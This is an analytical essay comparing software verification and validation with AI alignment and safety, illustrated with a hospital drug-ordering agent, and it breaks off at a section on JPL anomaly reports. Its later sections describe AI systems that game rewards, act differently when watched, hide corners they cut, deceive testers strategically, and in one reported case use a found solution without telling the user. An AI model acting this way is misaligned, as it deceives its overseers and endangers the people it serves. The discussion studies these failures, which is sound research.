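# Failures between the right goal and the right build: validation, verification and AI alignment

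## Two engineering questions and the argument that joins them

Verification and validation are two kinds of checks engineers make on a system before trusting it. To verify a system, they compare what they have built with a written description of what it should do. To validate it, they compare the system, or the description, with what people need. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, expressed the difference as two questions in a 1984 article: "Are we building the product right?" for verification, and "Are we building the right product?" for validation. He had already discussed the subject at a conference in *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (Boehm, 1979).

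Some writers on AI apply Boehm's two questions to their own field, matching alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers, users or society intend) with choosing the right goal, and safety with building the system correctly. Kaindl and Ferdigg's *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety* applies requirements engineering, the work of finding out and writing down what a system must achieve, to hypothetical superhuman AI. Whether the match holds depends partly on whether Boehm's questions are complete. A system can be what people asked for and meet its written specification, yet still cause harm because someone was wrong about the environment where it would operate.

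### Narrow and broad validation

Verification has a steadier meaning than validation. In *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, Pezzè and Young (2008) define it as checking that an implementation is consistent with a specification. The same document can serve as either one. A detailed design is the implementation when engineers check it against an overall design, and the specification when they check source code against it. In both cases they compare two descriptions. Validation compares a description, or a running system, with actual needs, which are not themselves a description. Pezzè and Young therefore expect validation to involve human judgement and disagreement, whereas a specification ought to be precise enough that nobody can dispute whether a given behaviour is acceptable. They call a system dependable if it is consistent with its specification and useful if it meets its real goals.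 Because people make mistakes when they write specifications, a dependable system may be useless.

Validation is a looser word. In a narrow sense it means checking that the stated requirements are what the people concerned want. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the international standard for requirements work, calls this "requirements validation" and defines it as confirmation that the requirements "define the right system as intended by the stakeholders". The standard also defines "requirements verification", which only checks that the requirements are well formed. A team can finish both before building anything. O'Reilly's *Requirements validation*, a textbook section, refers to the customer instead of the stakeholders and explains why to validate early. A mistake in the requirements usually costs far more to repair than one in design or coding, because engineers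 must then change the design and the code and test the system again.

The broad sense of validation covers the system at work in its setting. SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, gives a definition from the 2015 international standard on system life cycles, under which validation provides confidence that a system can do its job "in the intended operational environment". In its systems engineering handbook, NASA wants the future operators or users to carry out the validation whenever possible. In its software handbook, NASA also has reviewers of requirements consider the operational environment under both normal and abnormal conditions. The narrow and broad senses therefore differ in what they cover, which is a separate matter from whether the checking happens early or late.

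IEEE (2005), the engineers' professional body, goes further than any of these in its standard for software verification and validation. It defines validation to include any evidence that the software solves the right problem, for example that it models physical laws correctly, implements business rules and uses "the proper system assumptions". Engineers who follow the standard must also examine how the software interacts with its environment, its operators, its hardware and other software, and whether the limits of their models of the world are realistic. The current edition, IEEE (2025), covers systems, software and hardware together with their interfaces. False assumptions about the world fall within validation as IEEE defines it, and outside it only in the narrow sense of the term.

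Other definitions fall between these. In the ISO 9000 version that SEBoK reproduces, validation confirms that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use, which the SEBoK editors gloss as satisfying the needs of customers and users "as stated and agreed". On that reading, a system would pass validation if it met a need that everyone had agreed on but stated wrongly. Many practitioners do not distinguish validation from verification at all. In the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a US committee on Space Shuttle software traced verification to the Latin *veritas*, truth, and validation to *valere*, to be worth, but reported that software practitioners of the day made no attempt to separate the two activities.

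### Requirement, specification and world

The software engineering researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave a more exact account of what lies between the goal and the build. Zave recalls that when they began to work on formal methods for requirements, basic matters puzzled them, such as who controls an event and what it means to refine a requirement. They felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had cleared these up. The result was "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). People buy a system for what it changes in its environment, and Zave summarizes the paper's position as being that for requirements "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

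The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page, gives the paper's definitions. The environment is the part of the real world that bears on the project. The machine is the computer-based device that engineers will build and connect to it. Zave and Jackson then sort statements about the environment by grammatical mood. An indicative statement describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. An optative statement describes the environment as people would like it to be because of the machine. Three kinds of statement follow:

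- A **requirement**, R, is optative and expresses what the customer wants to hold in the world.
- A **domain assumption**, W, is indicative. It is a statement about the world that the engineers take to be true whatever the machine does.
- A **specification**, S, is optative too, but engineers must be able to implement it directly, so it may concern only what the machine can sense or do at its boundary with the world.

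The restriction on S needs a further distinction between shared actions, in which the machine takes part, and unshared ones, in which it does not. The environment controls some of the shared actions and the machine controls the rest. Jackson and Zave's example of a turnstile at the entry to a zoo shows why this matters. The zoo wants no more people to enter than have paid, but entering is an unshared action because the turnstile's controller has no sensor beyond the barrier. The shared actions are inserting a coin and pushing the barrier, which visitors control, and locking and unlocking the barrier, which the machine controls.

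The engineers therefore cannot hand the requirement to the controller as it stands. They need a specification in shared terms, roughly that the barrier must lock, and lock in time, whenever the number of pushes has caught up with the number of coins. They also need some facts about turnstiles: nobody gets in without pushing, each push lets one person through, and a locked barrier does not move. From the facts and the specification together, the requirement follows. A visitor who vaults the barrier defeats the requirement while the controller meets its specification to the letter. (Jackson's best-known example of the same trouble is an aircraft whose software had to infer from its wheels whether it was on the ground.)

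In symbols the claim is

W, S ⊢ R

where ⊢ means that one can derive the statement on the right from the statements on the left. The reasoning that supports it has the name "satisfaction argument", and van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, counts it among the subjects of Jackson's work, together with the questioning of requirements and assumptions. One condition is easy to overlook. W and S must be consistent with each other, because anything at all follows from a contradiction, and an engineer who had written an impossible S could "prove" any requirement from it.

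In 2000 Zave and Jackson, with Carl Gunter and Elsa Gunter, condensed the framework into "A reference model for requirements and specifications", which carries the argument down to the code. It has two more letters. P is the program and M is the machine on which the program runs, so that M is narrower here than the "machine" of 1997, which meant computer and program together. The programmers' task is to make sure that

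M, P ⊢ S

and if both claims hold, one can join them into W, M, P ⊢ R: given the world as it is, this program on this computer brings about what people wanted. S has dropped out of the joined claim. It serves as the meeting point between people who understand the world and people who understand the computer, and each group can work on its own half as long as both keep to the same S.

Verification, in the sense of checking the built system against its specification, concerns M, P ⊢ S. Narrow validation compares R with what people want. No formula captures that comparison, because the model does not include people's wants. Neither check covers the truth of W or the step from W and S to R. Testing the program against S cannot reveal that W is false, since the testers work from S. Interviews about people's wishes will not reliably reveal it either, because W is not a wish, and a hospital's directors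 can be as wrong about the state of their records as the programmers are.

Engineers do not agree on what to call the remaining work. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach students the model with a "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula", which puts the argument under validation in the broad sense. The model allows this, but checking the formula requires finding out facts and inspecting an inference, and a team that understands validation as asking the customer will do neither.

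The confusion shows in how people count defects. Another set of University of Waterloo course slides, *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, attributes 50–60% of software defects to the requirements phase, 15–30% to design and 10–20% to implementation. The lecturer concludes that engineers are bad at knowing what they want. Round figures on a slide are weak evidence, and the conclusion fits only part of them. The lecturer also says that erroneous behaviour arises either because somebody misunderstood or misdescribed the situation that causes it, or because the requirements never mention that situation. Misunderstanding a situation is an error about W, and a customer who wants exactly the right thing can still make it.

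### A hospital agent

Suppose that a hospital uses a software agent to place drug orders, and that the agent must never order a drug to which the patient is allergic. In the letters of the model:

- R: no patient has an allergic reaction to a drug that the agent ordered.
- W: the allergy field in every patient's record is complete.
- S: the agent never orders a drug that the field lists.

The satisfaction argument is short. Take any drug to which a given patient is allergic. By W, the field lists it. By S, the agent does not order it. So the agent orders nothing to which the patient is allergic, and no reaction to its orders can occur. (A careful engineer would add some quieter assumptions to W, for instance that the record belongs to the patient in the bed and that the pharmacy dispenses the drug that the agent ordered.)

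Now give the example some figures, all of them invented. Of 1,000 orders, 50 would harm the patient if nothing checked them. The field lacks 2% of allergies. Where it does list an allergy, the agent overlooks it once in 1,000 times. Write h for the 50 orders, q for the share of allergies missing and m for the agent's miss rate, and assume that the dangerous orders fall on missing and listed allergies in proportion. The expected number of harmful orders is then

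h × [q + (1 − q) × m] = 50 × [0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001] = 1 + 0.049.

About 1 harmful order comes from the false W, and about 0.049 from breaches of S. Perfect verification would prevent only the breaches, which account for 4.7% of the harm. If clerks filled half the gaps in the records, they would prevent about 0.5 harmful orders, ten times as many, without any change to the program.

| Per 1,000 orders | Harm from false W | Harm from breaches of S | Total |
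|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.00 | 0.049 | 1.05 |
| Agent never breaches S | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Half the gaps in the records filled | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.55 |
| Agent overlooks 1 listed allergy in 20 | 1.00 | 2.45 | 3.45 |

The proportions depend on the figures, and they are reversed in the last row. With an agent that careless, perfect verification would remove 71% of the harm, and the programmers would be right to start with verification. The two sources of harm are equal when the agent overlooks about one listed allergy in 49. The assumption of even spread may also be wrong in a real hospital, where staff perhaps record the most dangerous allergies most carefully. However, making the program conform to S will not reduce the figure of 1 in the first two rows.

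Perfect verification is an idealisation. Pezzè and Young remark that engineers almost never achieve complete correctness with respect to a non-trivial specification, and they illustrate the limits of testing with a function that only adds two 32-bit integers. The function has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at one test per nanosecond would take nearly 600 years (the 30,000 years in their book comes from an error in calculating 2^64). So the 4.7% is the most the hospital could gain from checking the program.

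The same hospital can fail in other ways. First, R might be wrong. An agent that ordered no drugs would satisfy "no allergic reactions" but leave the patients untreated. Narrow validation would catch this error, because any doctor the engineers showed R to would object that the hospital also wants its patients to have their medicines.

R can also be violated when W is true and S is met. Suppose a patient's allergy field contains the entry "penicillin", and the agent, following S as the programmers understood it, compares the name of each drug it is about to order with the names in that field. The record is complete in the sense that a nurse wrote the allergy down. But amoxicillin is a penicillin whose name doesn't appear in the field, so the agent orders it and the patient reacts. The fault is in the inference from "the field records the allergy" to "the field lists the drug". One could repair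 the inference by adding to W the assumption that the field names every drug in a class, but then the failure would come from that false assumption. Whether such a failure counts as a false premise or a bad inference therefore depends on how much the engineers wrote down, and sometimes one can tell only by checking their documents.

#### A blank field

An interface gap is a failure at the join between parts, teams or organisations, each of which did what it believed was its job. Suppose one team maintains the hospital's records and another builds the agent. In the records, a blank allergy field means that nobody has asked the patient. The agent's team knows that blanks are dangerous, so its specification requires the agent to hold the order and ask a nurse whenever it finds one. If the field reads "none known", the agent may go ahead. An export program passes the records to the agent, and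 its specification requires a valid code in every field. A blank is not a valid code, so the program sends "none known" instead, and the agent can go ahead with the order even though nobody has asked the patient about allergies.

Every part passes verification. The records hold what staff entered, the export program never sends an invalid code, and the agent would stop at a blank if it received one. Suppose that all the missing allergies belong to patients with blank fields. The agent's rule would then have caught the 1 harmful order that came from the incomplete records, but the export program lets it through. From the agent's side this can be called a false W, because the other programs are part of its environment and "none known" did not mean what the agent's team assumed. But that description doesn't explain how to find the fault. Someone has to compare the two specifications and notice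 that a distinction the agent relies on is lost in the export, and neither team has that task.

#### The nurses stop asking

In the last variation the parts fit and the records begin in good order. Nurses have always asked patients about allergies on admission, and this habit is what keeps the field 98% complete. Then the agent arrives. The nurses learn that it checks allergies, and some of them, being busy, stop asking. Suppose that the share of missing allergies rises from 2% to 10%. Harmful orders go up from about 1 to about 5 per 1,000, although the agent is no worse at its task than on the day of its installation. (Five is still far fewer than the 50 that would occur with no check, so the hospital might reasonably keep the agent.)

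The hospital now needs a requirement that nobody had written: staff must keep asking about allergies after the agent is in use, or the agent must prompt them to. This is an emergent requirement, which appears or gets noticed only when the system runs in its setting or beside other systems. It also does not quite fit the definitions. Zave and Jackson's indicative statements describe the world as it would be without the machine or in spite of it, and "the field is nearly complete" fairly described the hospital without the agent. The agent's arrival made the field less complete. An engineer who audited the records the week before installation would have found nothing wrong, and could have foreseen the problem only by predicting how the nurses would behave.

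### Five questions for a failure

After an accident, an investigator can nearly always write a stronger specification that would have prevented it, and so make any failure look like an oversight in S or a missing requirement. The model is more useful when the investigator applies it to what the engineers had written and believed before the accident. More than one of the questions below can have the answer "no", as with the blank field, and different evidence settles each.

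1. **Was R what people wanted?** The people concerned can answer this, though they may disagree with one another.
2. **Did the system meet S?** Engineers find out by testing the system, reading its code and going through its logs.
3. **Was W true?** Only observation of the world will tell, and it has to be the world at the time of the failure, with the system already at work in it.
4. **Did W and S yield R?** This is a matter of reasoning, which someone can check on paper before the system exists, provided that the assumptions are on the paper.
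5. **Did the parts' specifications fit together?** To answer it, someone must compare documents that belong to different teams, and sometimes to different organisations.

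## How alignment and safety have been matched to validation and verification

Boehm asked only two of these five questions: whether R was what people wanted, and whether the system met S. The proposal to sort AI problems in the same way divides them into alignment, which is deciding what a system should aim at, and safety, which is making sure the system reliably aims at it.

The proposal has merit because a wrong goal and an unreliable system need different remedies. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to win its users' approval, and the chatbot flatters them. Further tests against that objective will only confirm that the chatbot wins approval, so someone has to change the objective. If the objective is sound but the chatbot fails to meet it one day in ten, the engineers have to improve the training, and discussing values will not help. The two jobs also involve different people. Anyone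 affected by a system may reasonably have a view on its goal, but only people with access to the system can find out how often it reaches that goal.

The word "reliably" can be read in two ways. If it means that a system meets its specification, then safety is verification, and nobody is responsible for checking W. If it means that a system achieves its goal in the world as it is, then safety includes the truth of W, the step from W and S to R, and the joins between parts, which is far more than verification. Widening validation to include these would also change the proposal, but in a different way. The narrow reading is easier to test, and "the simple mapping" below refers to this reading, in which alignment is validation and safety is verification.

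### Both questions under robustness

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides research on robust AI into verification, validity, security and control. The article first came out in 2015 and was the basis of an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. It explains verification and validity with Boehm's two questions, using "validity" for what he called validation. Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control means keeping people able to correct a system that turns out to be wrong. The article therefore places both of Boehm's questions under robustness, its closest equivalent to safety.

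A verification theorem, for Russell and colleagues, has the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ". The assumptions φ do the work of W, and ψ is a formal requirement, which may or may not capture what people want. Because the theorem is conditional, engineers can prove it without error and still end up with a harmful agent:

- **φ is false and the agent violates ψ.** The hospital's agent orders penicillin for an allergic patient because the record is incomplete.
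- **φ is false and the agent does harm by satisfying ψ.** Suppose that the agent must hold certain orders until a nurse confirms them, and that the engineers assumed a nurse would always answer within minutes. At night nobody answers, and a patient goes without an urgent drug while the agent does exactly what ψ requires.
- **ψ is itself wrong.** The article's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It tips out its container and cleans up the same dirt again.

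Russell and colleagues count all of these as failures of validity. They also treat aligning an AI system's values with people's as a long-term problem of validity, since it may not be practical to write out human preferences for every domain. They say that a utility function capturing even one body of law is far beyond current capabilities. This agrees with half of the simple mapping. But their failures of validity also include false beliefs about the environment, which a designer can hold without any mistake about values.

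They also describe a kind of verification that would not catch such beliefs. Because designers of AI systems, unlike designers of ordinary software, know the system's environment only in part, it may be practical to verify only that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. The hospital's agent would pass this check in the case of the blank field, because it received "none known" and acted correctly on it.

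### Misaligned goals as a requirements problem

The requirements engineers Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) wrote in *Superintelligence Safety* that the worry about a superhuman AI possibly having goals slightly different from ours sounded like a requirements problem. King Midas did not specify his wish precisely enough, and neither does someone who tells a very powerful system only to make paperclips. Formal logic would make the request less ambiguous, but someone would still have to define what its terms refer to in the world, such as what counts as a paperclip, and the system could "misunderstand" the request there. Kaindl and Ferdigg see no general solution to incomplete requirements in current practice.

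The starting point is a later version of Zave and Jackson's formula, in which domain assumptions and plans together support the stakeholders' goals, quality constraints and preferences. This support is weaker than deductive proof (⊢), because new information can overturn the conclusion. In the hospital example, "no reaction" follows from the record until somebody discovers that the record belongs to another patient.

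Even this version covers only the goals of the people who want the system, not the system's own goals. In Tropos, a method for building software agents, designers break the stakeholders' goals down into goals for the agents, and the two sets stay aligned if the designers do this correctly. Kaindl and Ferdigg assume that a superintelligence would form new goals while running, and they call for a new formulation of the requirements problem to cover them. They add that perfect specification would not help against a malevolent system, which might not do what people had specified. In that case R and S are both correct but the system fails to meet S, so they are describing a verification problem as well as a requirements problem.

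Their vocabulary also reverses the simple mapping. They call the whole subject "superintelligence safety" and see a wrong goal as the central problem of safety, whereas the simple mapping assigns it to alignment. They expect little help from existing safety research, which they think deals mainly with hazards in the environment and failures of functions.

### Specify, validate, design, verify

Russell and Tegmark were also on the committee that drafted the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities that more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed. It organizes work on developing AI systems into what it calls a classic safety engineering framework. Developers specify the properties they want, validate that these are desirable, design and implement a system to meet the specification, and verify that it does.

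The glossary of the *Singapore Consensus* defines verification much as engineers do. It defines validation as ensuring that "the specification and the final system" meet the needs of the user, developer or society, which is broader than the narrow sense of the term. It uses "validity" to mean how well a test measures what it claims to measure, although two of the three people who had used that word for Boehm's question about whether the right product is being built were on the committee.

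Alignment spans several steps in this sequence. The glossary defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, which requires specification, design and verification together. The drafters explain that scientists largely do not understand what goals, if any, today's systems have, so much alignment research in practice just tries to ensure that AI behaves as intended. Safety is broader still. The drafters define "safe" as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", and the four steps make up only one of three areas of work, alongside risk assessment and control after deployment. When the organisers revised the priorities in 2026, they kept the steps and the definitions but added societal resilience as a fourth area, because incidents of misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

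The simple mapping fails because validation and verification are things developers do, while alignment and safety are what they hope to achieve by doing them.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind means to avoid severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They have in mind an AI that does at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They group the risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because that affects which remedies work:

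- **Misuse:** a user has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and nobody could have prevented it just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

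They warn that the areas overlap and may leave some risks out.

A system "knowingly" causes harm, in the broad sense used here, if the reason for its harmful output lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not state that reason. Shah and colleagues contrast this with an assistant that jokes about death to a user who, unknown to the assistant, is at a funeral. The joke is a mistake because the reason for the harm lies in the surroundings. Harm caused by an incomplete allergy record would likewise be a mistake. Shah and colleagues also mention that medical staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, so an AI system that can access only the digital records may make a poor decision.

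One can assess misalignment by examining the model, at least for specific inputs, but assessing mistakes and structural risks requires examining the wider deployment. Shah and colleagues put both of these out of scope. For mistakes, they argue that standard safety engineering works well where there is no adversary, and that a short run of well-meant outputs will rarely cause significant harm to humanity, which is the scale of harm that concerns them. They see exceptions in military use and in research that unknowingly produces a dangerous technology. They also list remedies for mistakes: more capable systems, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, "shields" that check an action before the system carries it out, and release in stages. They leave structural risks aside because each tends to need its own treatment, often through new norms or institutions that an AI developer can hardly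 supply. They think better alignment techniques would at least make it easier to carry out whatever solution people chose.

Given the plan's threshold for harm, these are fair reasons for limiting its scope, but they don't show that mistakes are rare or minor. Safety engineering reduces mistakes only where people do it, and even a more capable agent can't read about an allergy that nobody wrote down, though it might think to ask. Many of the failures that fall between Boehm's two questions are mistakes or structural risks, the two areas the plan leaves out. A false W typically leads to a mistake. An interface gap leads to a mistake or a structural risk, depending on how many parties it involves and how long it takes to do harm.

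### Harm from a system that meets its specification

Safety engineers have a more basic objection to the mapping. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objected that AI developers had come to equate safety with whether a system meets its intent. On this account, value alignment is one kind of system requirement, a statement of what people need the system to do, while safety means preventing the system from having harmful effects on its environment. Engineers determine safety requirements by asking what harm might follow even if the system meets its specification.

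Khlaaf illustrates the difference with an automated car. One system requirement is that the car move into the appropriate lane for its next turn. The matching safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A driver braking at that rate loses about 7 km/h each second. A car that cuts in front of a van to reach its lane meets the system requirement but may cause a crash. If the specification contained only the system requirement, even perfect verification would not make the car safer.

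A defender of the mapping can reply that the rule about lane boundaries is also a requirement, because people who want to turn left also want not to hit the van. A car aligned with everything they want would obey both rules, so the crash shows only that someone stated their wishes incompletely, which is a failure of validation. Khlaaf anticipates part of this reply and answers that even a well-intentioned specification will leave some harms unexplored, so engineers still need a risk assessment. The defender is right that the rule is a requirement, but does not explain how anyone comes to write it. Passengers interviewed about their wishes could not have supplied the figure of 2 metres per second squared, because arriving at it takes a study of traffic.

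Stretching "intent" to cover every harm also makes claims of misalignment untestable. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, distinguishes two meanings of misalignment: deviation from a target that people fixed beforehand, and a harmful outcome. Almost any harm is "unintended" in retrospect, so if harm alone proves misalignment, the word can explain every failure. Suppose an AI system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction that is harmless as far as anyone knows, and a new pathogen that relies on a similar interaction later emerges. The system did what people wanted, but circumstances changed afterwards. Großmann compares this to negligence law, which judges an action by what a person could have known at the time.

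A system can also do harm because it follows someone's intent. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They think other approaches to alignment could in principle avoid the increase. Whether a system that obeys a malicious user counts as aligned depends on whose intent is the standard. Shah and colleagues use the developer's intent, but that may also be bad for everyone else. Khlaaf's distinction therefore holds, at least as a warning that a system can match a specification or an intention and still do harm.

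### Nothing to verify against

Another objection is that nobody can verify an AI model's safety, because verification needs a standard that the system could fail. A metal rod, for example, must carry a certain load for a certain time within a certain range of temperatures, so a tester can pass it for one use and reject it for another. Red-teamers, who attack a language model to find dangerous behaviour, can check for many known kinds of failure, but they have no standard for which results are acceptable for which use. On this argument, it is meaningless to claim to have verified a model's safety, and a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without stating what people can safely use it for and showing that it meets a standard for that use.

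The best reply concerns the same rod. Put it in a car, first in a world with a safety standard for such rods and then in a world without one, and the car is equally safe in both. It would be foolish to use an unrated rod, but a foolish choice can still turn out to be safe. A standard is also of no use unless it is a reasonable one, and people cannot define "reasonable" without falling back on common sense at some point. (In Boehm's terms, someone has to validate the standard.)

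The reply is correct about the rod, but the objection still applies to what people are entitled to claim. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a blog post by a researcher on existential risk from AI, calls the remaining difficulty "the assurance problem", meaning the problem of telling whether we have succeeded in aligning a system. The post treats it as separate from alignment and potentially much harder, because developers train a model by trial and error and do not program its goals. According to the post, a company that says its model is aligned means only that the model seems aligned to the company. A model could be aligned without anyone having grounds to say so, but the simple mapping conflates the two because it makes safety a matter of checking.

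Some people argue that safety is a property of how a model is used, not of the model itself. A chatbot that invents court cases is harmless in a game but dangerous in a law firm. If they are right, each use would need its own standard, rather than one standard for the model. Developers have begun to publish specifications or "constitutions" for their models, which give testers something to check against. But a single document written for all users of a general-purpose model cannot contain the requirements of a particular hospital.

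### Misalignment as a bug

Yoav Hollander argues for a closer match between the two fields in Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), which presents many misalignments as bugs of a familiar kind. Hollander has a stake in the answer, since Foretellix works on verifying automated vehicles and Hollander helped invent coverage-driven verification, a systematic way of sampling the situations a system might face. The post defines a system as aligned if it reliably does what the people it acts for intend, across the situations where they deploy it. This definition makes reliability part of alignment, whereas the simple mapping assigns it to safety.

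Bugs and misalignments overlap, but there are examples of each without the other. A medical AI that misses a rare disease because its training never included it has a bug and is not misaligned. Hollander then describes six imaginary failures of such an AI, which run roughly from ignorance to concealment:

1. **Reward misspecification.** The AI marks borderline symptoms as "resolved" because this improves its reward and nobody has told it that this is wrong.
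2. **Goal misgeneralisation.** It is careful when a doctor is watching and cuts corners when none is, because in training the cases with a doctor present were also the more severe ones.
3. **Motivated reasoning.** The reward favours an expensive treatment. The AI prescribes it, gives a reasonable clinical justification, and means what it says.
4. **Knowing reward-satisfaction.** It knows that its constitution forbids cutting corners, and does so openly because the reward is high enough.
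5. **Partial hiding.** It cuts corners and conceals this, but only where it expects someone to check.
6. **Strategic deception.** It has a hidden objective that lasts from one task to the next, recognises when people are testing it, and adapts to the tests.

On this account, all of these failures except strategic deception are like bugs, so engineers can find them by testing and often fix them by improving the specification. They can add the missing rule about borderline symptoms, test severe cases with no doctor present, and catch partial hiding by testing unusual situations the AI had no reason to prepare for. Strategic deception is different because the AI adapts to the measurement itself.

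The bug-like cases have different causes. Reward misspecification is an error in what the developers asked for. Knowing reward-satisfaction is a failure to meet S, because the developers' constitution rightly forbids the behaviour and the system does it anyway. Misalignment in Hollander's taxonomy therefore falls under both of Boehm's questions.

Calling a problem a specification bug also helps developers repair it more than it helps them foresee it. Hollander reports a real case in which a stationary delivery robot blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a crossing. Nobody had written that a robot could be unsafe while doing nothing, because nobody had thought of it. Such gaps are obvious once found, but developers cannot list them all beforehand.

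The taxonomy has little support so far. Its six cases are hypothetical, and the attempt to match them with behaviour Anthropic reported for its Fable 5 model is very tentative, according to Hollander. The attempt produced no clear example of reward misspecification or goal misgeneralisation, but it did produce one of what the post classes as partial concealment, in which a coding agent found a finished reference solution in the project's history, used it, and did not mention it in its report to the user.

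An alignment researcher might answer that the possibility of strategic deception undermines the tests for everything else, since a deceptive system would also produce good results. Hollander largely accepts this. When testers stop finding new bugs, the remaining risk may be acceptable, the testing may have got stuck, or the system may be adapting to the tests. Removing the ordinary bugs makes it easier to tell these explanations apart, but it does not rule out adaptation, and Hollander allows that strategic deception may account for most of the risk.

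### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers make a similar distinction between outer and inner alignment. **Outer alignment** means that the training objective, such as the reward that training increases, matches what people want. **Inner alignment** means that the trained model pursues that objective. Shah and colleagues describe two similar sources of misalignment. In specification gaming, the reward or the training data give the system incentives that conflict with its designers' wishes. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to bad outputs in new situations.

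Judging outer alignment is like narrow validation, because people compare a stated objective with what they want. Judging inner alignment is like verification, because researchers compare a trained model with the objective its developers set. Shah and colleagues give the example of a coding system rewarded according to how many of its proposed changes go into use. The developers want good code, but a shoddy change that slips past the reviewers earns the same reward as a good one, so the objective is wrong. Both "write good code" and "get changes into use" fit the training, so the system could learn either goal. If it learns the second, it may exploit any loosening of oversight.

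Inner alignment resembles verification less closely. A specification can define what a machine must do for every input, while training scores only the behaviour that occurs during it. Hollander's AI, which is careful in front of doctors, would illustrate this exactly if every severe case in training had a doctor present and every mild case had none.

| Case | Rule A: take extra care if the case is severe | Rule B: take extra care if a doctor is present | In the training data? |
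|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, doctor present | Extra care | Extra care | Yes |
| Mild, no doctor | Routine care | Routine care | Yes |
| Severe, no doctor | Extra care | Routine care | No |
| Mild, doctor present | Routine care | Extra care | No |

Both rules score perfectly in training, so no check against the training data can tell them apart. A model that learned Rule B violates its specification if the specification is the rule the developers intended. If the specification is only what the reward and the data determined, the model conforms to it, and the fault is that the specification left two cases open. Shah and colleagues lean towards this second description, since they trace goal misgeneralisation to an underspecified system.

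With two features, developers can test the two missing rows. Twenty features with two values each give 1,048,576 combinations (2^20), and a patient has more than twenty features. Großmann cites a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a simple neural network has a given non-trivial alignment property on every possible input, which means that no known method does it quickly in all cases. For architectures that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable, so no method can settle every case. These results concern the worst case, and developers may still be able to verify particular properties of restricted systems.

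### Versions of the mapping that survive

None of these authors defines alignment as validation and safety as verification. Khlaaf's lane-change example gives a good reason not to, because it shows that a system can pass verification and still be unsafe.

The weaker claim that alignment involves getting requirements right holds up well. Khlaaf agrees with Kaindl and Ferdigg on this, although they use "safety" in nearly opposite ways. The *Singapore Consensus* treats validation and verification as two kinds of work that alignment and safety both need, which is also sound.

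The version closest to the original proposal matches outer alignment with narrow validation and inner alignment with verification. The analogy is useful as long as the training objective is understood to be an incomplete specification. But outer and inner alignment are both parts of alignment, and neither concerns whether W is true.

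## Spacecraft anomaly reports: requirements found after the system was built

The hospital example used invented figures, but real ones are available from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which builds and flies planetary spacecraft for NASA. JPL's engineers file a report whenever a spacecraft does something unexpected in testing or in flight. Between 1993 and 2004, Robyn Lutz, a software engineer there, published several studies of JPL's records, asking how much of the trouble came from requirements and how much from the code.

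### Errors found in testing Voyager and Galileo

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined 387 software errors from two missions to the outer planets, Voyager and Galileo. Engineers had found them during integration and system testing, when the parts already existed and the teams were putting them together. Of these errors, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo counted as safety-related, because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. (Nobody flies on these spacecraft, so "safety" here mostly means the survival of the mission.)

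Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake that led to it, such as misreading an interface specification. Lutz then traced the mistake to whatever in the project's way of working had made it likely, such as poor communication between the systems engineers and the programmers.

At the first step, about half of the safety-related errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) involved functions that existed but did the wrong thing. The rest involved missing operations (often a check on whether incoming data were reasonable), wrong values in a condition or limit, or faulty interactions with other components. An investigator who stopped here would blame most of these errors on bad programming and ask for more verification.

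In the second step, however, the main cause apart from the faulty interactions was that people had not recognised or understood a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind, a requirement was missing.

The faulty interactions came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and people outside it, and rarely from poor communication within the team. Often nobody had documented the hardware's behaviour or passed on an interface's specification, so the programmers worked from false assumptions about the equipment around their software. In Zave and Jackson's model these are errors in W, and they arose at interfaces, like the trouble with the blank allergy field. Lutz advised projects to "modularize responsibility" without also "modularizing communication".

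Errors that did not threaten safety came more often from the design phase. Safety-related functional faults were more than twice as likely as other functional faults to come from imprecise or unsystematic specifications. Of the errors that involved a wrong value in a condition or limit, 73% were safety-related, compared with 54% of all 387 errors. Requirements therefore look more important when one weights errors by the harm they could do than when one counts them equally. But testers caught all of these errors before launch, so the study can't show which kinds escape testing.

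### What JPL's anomaly reports record

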